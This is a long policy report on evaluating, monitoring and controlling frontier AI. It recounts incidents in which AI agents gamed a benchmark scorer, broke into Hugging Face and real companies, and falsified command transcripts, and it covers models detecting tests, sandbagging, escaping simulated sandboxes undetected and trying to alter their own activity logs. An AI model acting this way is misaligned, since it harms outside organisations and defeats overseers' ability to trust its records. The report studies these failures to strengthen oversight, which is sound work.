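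None of these replies would justify a long slowdown by one country. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that the effort would work "only if it is done internationally", and that doing it badly could make things worse. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

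## What tests can show before a model is used

Tests answer narrower questions than whether a model is safe enough to use, and they are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Regulators considering a licence, auditors checking a company's safety plan and developers deciding whether to release a model all need test results to help them judge whether it is safe enough. A country that has slowed AI development would probably look at much the same results to decide when to speed up again.

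### Four kinds of test

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. To test hacking, evaluators often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). If the model succeeds by the intended route, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have needed a better prompt, more time or another tool. Sometimes the task itself is flawed. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly until July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The benchmark's creators think that many of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

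Safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to access a dangerous capability. Testers disguise harmful requests in many ways and try to get them past the model's refusals and its classifiers, separate programs that scan for dangerous content. The result depends on how hard the testers try. A filter that withstands 40 hours of expert attack might fail in the 41st, and once one person posts a working jailbreak online, anyone can copy it. A test report is therefore more useful if it includes how much effort the testers made as well as whether they got through.

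Behaviour tests look at what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A clean result is more convincing if the same test has caught a model known to be bad. Anthropic produced some evidence of this kind in August 2026 by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. It then put the model through simulations based partly on that summer's hacking incidents, with another AI model faking the computers' responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. None of the several public Anthropic models put through the same simulations behaved as badly. So the test can detect the effects of this kind of bad training, though perhaps not of others.

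Novice studies measure how much a model helps someone without expertise. A model might answer every exam question on virology and still give advice that a beginner can't follow. The commercial version of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, passed such a study because it improved novices' results by three percentage points over a search engine, and the limit was five.

Suppose there were 50 people in each group, and their scores typically varied by 20 points around the average. The difference between two groups would then have a margin of error of about eight points. The unrestricted version's rise of 25 points is clearly over the limit. But the commercial version's true rise could be as much as 11 points, so the study does not establish that it meets the standard it appeared to pass. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 770 people in each group, which is a large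 trial to run for every new model.

### One government evaluation

The AI Security Institute test that went wrong in July 2026 began as a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. The test covered seven models in 122 runs, all with open internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs that went outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

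The institute learned about the agents' behaviour from a test meant to measure their skill. It cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A mistake in the instructions led agents in some runs to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

None of the other five models did this in the remaining 44 runs, but this is weak evidence in their favour. If the runs were split equally, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of runs would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

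### Ten thousand clean runs

The same reasoning applies to much larger tests. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

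Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion runs without a failure.

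How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. Most users will never ask for help with a biological weapon. If 1,000 of those billion uses were serious attempts to get such help, and the 10,000 test runs were equally realistic attempts, the bound would imply at most 0.3 successes on average. Testers can therefore learn more by concentrating on dangerous situations than by sampling ordinary conversations. But attackers can also concentrate on the methods that seem most likely to work, and they can keep trying.

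After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. At that rate, a tester who did only 10,000 runs would have had about a 65% chance of seeing no such failure.

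Even that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. Four of the six failures came from one exercise, where the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. A tester who left out that exercise would probably have seen far fewer failures. Anthropic has since raised its count from three incidents to four. The AI Security Institute's runs weren't independent either, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

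### Why the true risk can be higher

The 3/*n* bound also holds only if the test runs resemble real use. OpenAI found that the misbehaviour in its July tests came mainly from agents that did an extremely large amount of reasoning, so a short evaluation that used little compute might have missed it. A mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. When OpenAI later repeated the exercise with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the agents that caused the harm were running without those protections. A regulator would need results for each way the developer uses the model, including inside the company.

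Testers may also fail to draw out a capability. They have weeks with a model, while its users may have years to find better prompts and tools. Some abilities may appear only when many agents work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do together. A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

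A further problem is that models can recognise tests. In 2025, researchers found models stating unprompted in their written reasoning that they were being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability directly by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best within each of the three major developers' families.

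These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. They do not show how often models notice without prompting, or whether they then act differently. The scores also depend on how the researchers word the question. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

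Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's incidents, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026, and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but continued its attack. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

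Clues that a scenario is a test may lead a model to behave better than it would unobserved, or to behave badly because it treats the scenario as a game. Running the same test with and without those clues would help evaluators check for both.

### Testing securely

The most basic protection is to isolate the model being tested. When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. They should check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision, ideally with the sandbox inside another one. A live monitor should end any run that goes beyond the permitted scope.

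Testers must also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for solutions elsewhere. In the instructions, they must specify which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants these boundaries phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

A secure test also has to protect the model's parameters from theft. Under Anthropic's rules, the sandbox's only outside connection is to the interface testers use to access the model. The parameters can stay on the developer's computers, so someone who broke into the test laboratory would not find a copy there. The developer still has to protect those computers. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the parameters.

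Test material also needs protection because access to it can inflate a model's score. Some of OpenAI's agents found ExploitGym's research paper and code online and used them to work out how to generate correct answers without solving the tasks. A model may also see published questions during training and score well by remembering them. But if an evaluator keeps everything secret, nobody else can judge whether the test was any good. One compromise would be to publish the method and let a second trusted laboratory inspect the questions.

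To do useful work, outside testers need unusual access, such as to versions of a model with fewer safeguards and to records of its reasoning. Every organisation with that access is another place where something can go wrong. All the Anthropic incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, after a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testers had found further cases in July. Shutting outsiders out would still be a mistake, because the public would then have to rely on the developer's own account.

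Isolation makes a test less realistic, so the AI Security Institute will still allow internet access in some of its tests. But it will now require a specific reason each time, and it is building finer controls over what an agent can reach.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of a test environment began in May 2026, when OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI wanted most of the agents to work alone, but some of them began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and also found ways to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the messages or did not understand their significance.

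On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages, and the company resumed its hacking evaluations.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. One agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

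The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They could have submitted these answers, but they had read in the benchmark's paper that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained.

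On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 of them eventually took part. They gained deep access to several parts of its systems and obtained some private data before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's research computers and by 19 July had full administrative control of one group of machines.

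OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and told the public the next day. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its other agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

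### What METR found

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying how the agents had behaved. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

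The agents organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others found agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help the group. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. A few refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical".

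METR found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, which may be its most worrying finding for evaluators. The agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones. In a shorter account of the work, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, evaluators rely on the transcript to know what a model did, so a model that can alter the transcript can undermine the whole test.

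The investigation had significant limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the published version, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied to them, but wasn't confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis, but METR took no payment.

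The agents' actions seem well established, because METR could trace messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It is less certain why the agents acted this way. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

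### What would settle the question

Tests can already support refusing approval, as in the ban on publishing Heron's parameters. Approving a model requires evidence that the tests would have caught a dangerous one. Developers and governments could do much more to collect that evidence.

One way to test the evaluators would be for an independent group to prepare a set of models, give some of them a hidden dangerous ability or a tendency to misbehave, and ask the evaluators to find them. If the evaluators caught all of 30 such models, the 3/*n* rule would put their miss rate below about 10%, at least for the kinds of problems the group had planted. They would also have to avoid flagging too many of the harmless models as dangerous. Anthropic's experiment with the cheating model is a step in this direction, but the same company made the model and designed the test.

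Before each release, evaluators could also record how often they expect the model to fail. Comparing these predictions with incidents a year later would show whether the tests resembled real use. If models that passed kept causing the harms they were tested for, regulators should stop treating a pass as grounds for approval. The comparison would need good incident reports, which few laws yet require.

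Researchers also need to find out whether models behave differently because they know they are being tested. Evaluators could rely much more on good results if models behaved equally well when they mistook a test for real use. If models behaved noticeably worse, evaluators would have to disregard results from any test that a model could recognise.

What tests can show may differ from one danger to another. If a model fails at even simple hacking tasks after skilled testers have tried hard to get more out of it, it is probably safe to approve as far as hacking is concerned. It is much harder to show that a highly capable agent will almost never attack a real system. A regulator would first have to set a maximum acceptable rate, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, and a few thousand test runs could not show that the agent met a strict limit.

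## Monitoring models in use

Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so monitoring it in actual use can catch failures that are too rare to appear in tests or that depend on conditions nobody thought to test, such as a new tool or a thousand agents sharing a message board. Monitoring also becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its newer models, and it both tests them and monitors them during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

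A monitor works on real events, so a model may already have done harm when the alarm sounds. Even then, the monitor's records help people work out what happened. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts. It describes oversight as a sequence of auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards.

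Monitoring takes place at four levels: automated checks on requests and outputs, review of what agents do and write, identity checks on certain customers, and incident reports to a public authority.

### Requests and outputs

When a customer sends a request to Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, a small classifier can score it for signs of weapons work before Heron answers. A second classifier can score the answer before the customer reads it. Only the company that runs Heron has access to these requests and answers. Its software can block the answer or flag the account, and its staff can later suspend the customer.

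These checks take little enough computation to run on every request and answer, but a single request or answer provides little context for telling a defender from an attacker. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests also looking for unusual patterns in how much computation customers use. This could work for tasks that are prone to misuse and benefit from a lot of computation, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. The provider would learn that a customer had run a very large job without reading its contents.

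None of this applies to an open-weight model on a user's own machine, where nobody else has anything to monitor.

### Actions and written reasoning

An agent may take hundreds of actions to answer one request. A monitor can examine the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before acting). Developers typically have one frontier AI agent review another's actions and reasoning, and also use ordinary network security, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor can block an action, pause the agent or alert staff.

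An agent's reasoning is useful to a monitor because the same action can have different purposes. An agent that copies a file of passwords may be making a backup its user requested or preparing to break into a system, and the monitor may be able to tell which from the agent's reasoning. The agent may also write down a plan well before it acts, which gives the monitor time to raise the alarm.

Long tasks give a monitor many chances to catch harmful behavior. If a harmful project takes ten steps and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, all ten go unnoticed in only about 1 in 1,000 projects. Monitoring offers much less protection if whatever hides one step also hides the rest, or if the first step does the damage.

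### A hundred harmful actions in ten million

Suppose Heron's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. That sounds like an excellent monitor, and it does catch 99 of the 100. But it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 actions, which produces 99,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

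99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. The result is so low because harmful actions are rare to begin with, which statisticians call a low base rate.

If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, the company needs more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each would check 96 alarms a day and find a real one about every two working weeks. Anyone would find it hard to stay alert in that job. The company could instead block every flagged action automatically. That might be tolerable if an agent only had to try another approach, but relying on alarms alone would be a poor way to decide which customers to report to the police.

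Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more harmful action, while halving the false alarm rate would save reviewers about 50,000 checks. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 100,000.

The usual solution is a second stage of review. A slower and more expensive monitor, perhaps a large model that reads the agent's whole session, examines only the 100,000 or so flagged actions. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, people receive about 94 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so roughly one in 12 is real. A dozen reviewers could check them at five minutes each, or about 70 could spend half an hour on each. However, the second stage also increases the number of harmful actions that get through from one to six.

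This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If the same harmless actions trigger both monitors, the second might still flag a fifth of the false alarms, and the company would need about 200 reviewers. A law that requires developers to "monitor" their models could therefore produce anything from a useful warning system to alerts that nobody reads. A regulator would need to know the false alarm rate, the number of reviewers and how long alarms wait for review, as well as the share of harmful actions the monitor catches.

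### Models that are harder to monitor

The 99% in that example now looks optimistic. The AI Security Institute has been tracking how easy models are to monitor during its pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December post, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

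Models can now solve harder problems without writing out any working. The institute measured this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. 凤凰网 reports that earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less evidence to examine if the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down. Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

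The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The test used an unreleased version with its safeguards switched off. Because the models were told to escape, the result measures their ability to do so and is weak evidence of how often they would do it unprompted.

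The monitor did catch nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But the institute sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Researchers had warned that this might happen. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described readable reasoning as fragile because it might depend on how developers trained models at the time. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and rewarding reasoning that looks good could make the text a less faithful record of how the model reached a decision. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring, but that reassurance lasted less than a year.

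The best evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which studied two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control its written reasoning. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so the improvement that makes a model more capable also seems to make its thinking less visible. Some changes to model architecture had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

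Wang and colleagues call both signs imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. If they are right, developers may have to give up some capability to keep a model's reasoning readable, because avoiding a few bad training methods will not be enough. A company has little reason to give up capability unless its rivals do too.

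Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the problem has gone. In September, safety researchers complained that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a standard way to do so. It breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and gives each an indicator for developers to publish. When several indicators go wrong at once, the one earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. These indicators would be more useful to a regulator than a company's general assurance that it monitors its agents.

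### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks work even when a model's reasoning is unreadable, because they concern the customer. "Know your customer" rules already require banks to establish who their clients are, and several proposals would extend the idea to AI. Microsoft wants providers to check anyone who obtains frontier-scale computing power or special access to high-risk capabilities. Providers would establish who ultimately controls that access and watch for signs of account takeover or serious misuse.

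A cloud company would see the customer's name, owners, key staff and stated purpose, as well as how many chips the customer rented and for how long. It would not need to read the customer's data or code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which providers add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a training run would reach it after around 70 million chip-hours. A warning set at half the threshold would go off at 35 million chip-hours, which a customer with 10,000 chips would reach in almost five months.

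The provider could then ask questions or refuse further service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter plan, under which providers would have to keep usage logs tied to customers' identities and turn away unverified customers above a threshold. Regulators would inspect those records, so they could find out who was training large models before any company announced one.

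Each provider knows only what it sells, so it cannot total what a customer buys from several providers. A company that owns its data centres, as Google does, has no outside provider to check it. Rules also differ between countries, so Microsoft wants governments to agree on common triggers for closer checks.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the companies would also have had to report any dealings with a foreign customer that they knew could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

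Developers can also check their own users. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask some people for a government identity document and a selfie. A company spokesperson said the checks applied to a small group whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Users need a way to appeal when most alarms are false. But a passport doesn't show what someone intends, so identity checks are better at deterring misuse and tracing it afterwards than at recognising it.

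### Reports to a public authority

An authority that receives incident reports from several companies can compare them, whereas each company can monitor only its own models. For example, agents at three developers might each exploit the same weakness in a popular software tool, and each developer might dismiss its own case as a one-off. An authority with all three reports could recognize the pattern and warn the tool's other users.

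A shared reporting channel might also have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face work out sooner who was behind July's attack. OpenAI would still have needed the internal monitor it lacked, because a company cannot report something it hasn't noticed.

Voluntary reporting has been patchy. CalMatters (2025) cited Stanford research that found only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents. State laws now set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's SB 53 aims to have severe events tracked and addressed promptly. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no emergency response. If the state learned from a report that a catastrophe was imminent, SB 53 would give it no special power to intervene.

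An authority that demands a report of every odd agent action will receive too many, the same problem as the monitor with 100,000 false alarms, and will have far fewer staff to review them. But if it asks only for reports of disasters, it will miss the warnings that come before them. According to the Carnegie report on SB 53, California still has to decide how to triage incident information.

Microsoft's proposal seems sensible. It would require companies to report a defined set of critical incidents and give them a separate, protected channel for near misses and newly discovered weaknesses. Aviation has a comparable arrangement. An engineer is more likely to report a near miss if the authority won't use the report to punish her employer. The protection should not cover concealment, because a company could otherwise label a serious incident a near miss and escape the consequences.

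### Inside the developer's own offices

Outsiders can observe internal deployment less than any other stage. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, rivals compare it with their own and journalists write about it. Internal use produces none of these signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, so governments and the public learn about it mostly when a company chooses to tell them. Customer identity checks do not help, because the users are the company's own staff and agents.

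The internal version may also be the more dangerous one. Companies often configure models differently for internal use, give them privileged access and assign them high-stakes work, according to the same paper. An agent that helps with AI research may be able to read the company's code, use its computers and change its software, possibly including the software that monitors the agent. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that Astra agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that agents had succeeded in altering it. Records are more trustworthy if the agent cannot reach them, which is one reason Microsoft wants controls outside the model to keep records that others can verify.

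California learns about internal use mainly from risk summaries, which developers send to its Office of Emergency Services every three months by default. In July 2026, the agents at OpenAI took three days to go from leaving a note to attacking another company. Quarterly summaries might show that a developer's monitoring was inadequate, but only live monitoring could catch such an attack.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly tightened their sandboxes after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what models can do. Outside experts can help by testing the monitors as well as the models. In March 2026, for example, a METR researcher tried to find weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,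 2026).

### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. In the earlier example, staff at a company with only one stage of monitoring would look into about 100,000 harmless actions a day, some of which would involve this kind of private information. Adding the second stage reduces the number to about 1,000. A more precise monitor therefore protects privacy as well as saving money.

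*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* proposes rules under which particular logs are kept and inspected only when a highly precise first check indicates a specific kind of misuse, such as work on pathogens. Almost no one's logs would then be kept or inspected. But investigators often need to know what happened before the check flagged misuse, and they can't find out if the company kept no earlier logs. A reasonable compromise might be to keep encrypted logs for a few weeks and then delete them unless the check has flagged misuse.

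Identity checks also create collections of documents that thieves want. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that governments force people to hand over the same information that security experts tell them to protect. His example is the theft in November 2026 of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders, through a server belonging to a contractor for municipal recycling centres. The breach shows how a minor supplier can expose a large population, though it did not involve identity checks on AI customers. Anthropic's users have also criticised the data retention policies of Persona, the outside firm that checks their documents.

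These are good reasons not to require proof of identity from everyone who wants help with a letter, but they are much weaker reasons to exempt a customer renting 10,000 chips, which is usually a company with little personal privacy at stake. The case for exempting a developer's internal agents is similarly weak, because their records mostly concern code and experiments. Better monitoring would therefore intrude least on the public during internal use, which is also the least observed stage.

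The main objection to giving the government transcripts of agents doing AI research is trade secrecy. A transcript could reveal methods that cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a government office holding many of them would attract spies. SB 53 already forbids the state's incident reports to include trade secrets or information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, according to the statute's text on CounselStack.

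The need for secrecy justifies withholding transcripts from the public but not from inspectors, who could read them on the company's premises, as Illinois will let auditors do with unredacted documents. Some details of a monitor should also stay confidential, because knowing exactly what it flags would help people evade it. A company could still publish how often its monitor misses planted examples of misbehaviour, how many of its alarms are false and how long alarms go unreviewed.

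## Keeping people in control

An alarm about Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is useful only if someone can act on it. Most proposals for frontier AI promise "human control" or "human oversight", but those terms could mean anything from a doctor signing every prescription to a legislature having passed one law three years ago.

### Four kinds of control

Suppose a hospital uses Heron to order medicines. A pharmacist could approve each order before it goes out, or watch as Heron sends the orders itself and step in when something looks wrong. The hospital could also leave Heron to run unwatched and rely on being able to switch it off, or managers could decide in advance that Heron may order antibiotics but never opioids. A rule that required "human control" without specifying which kind would let the hospital choose the cheapest.

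| What people do | What they need most | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Time to examine it and the competence to judge it | They approve without really checking |
| Supervise and step in | Up-to-date information and permission to interrupt | They notice too late |
| Shut the system down | Authority to give the order and a switch that the system can't disable | Nobody with authority knows there is a problem |
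| Decide what the system may do | An understanding of its abilities and a way to enforce limits | The system takes on new work that nobody has reconsidered |

Heron's obedience matters a great deal when a supervisor types "stop" and relies on Heron to comply. It matters least when the ordering software won't send anything without the pharmacist's approval, because that check doesn't depend on Heron following an instruction.

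Shutting down a system takes little time, but someone first has to know it is necessary. A 35-second stop like OpenAI's would not have helped in July 2026, when the company took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

People who check a machine's work often trust it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may accept a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

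*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but not enough to make their review reliable. A good commercial product would make far fewer errors, which might make reviewers even less alert, though this experiment didn't test that.

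Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The trial was small, and part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice in those three cases.

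One remedy is to make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Another is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. Both remedies reduce the time the AI saves, which is usually why the company bought it.

### Twice the code

Programmers already review one another's work and keep records of it, so software is a good place to study how AI affects human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The share of changes that developers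 later undid had not risen.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as the company's output doubled, but this doesn't show that quality was unaffected. They looked at reverts, which happen only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and would rather undo the change than fix it. They acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also can't attribute the whole increase in output to AI. They cautiously estimate that adopting and using it raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

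Meanwhile, the company's pull requests roughly tripled but its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered about 84% by the end, up from 19%. On these figures, the number of pull requests reviewed by people more than doubled, while the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

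That trade-off may be sensible for a company selling customer-support software, but it is a poor guide to what would happen at a frontier developer, where the change that matters might be one among a million and an agent might have written it to look harmless.

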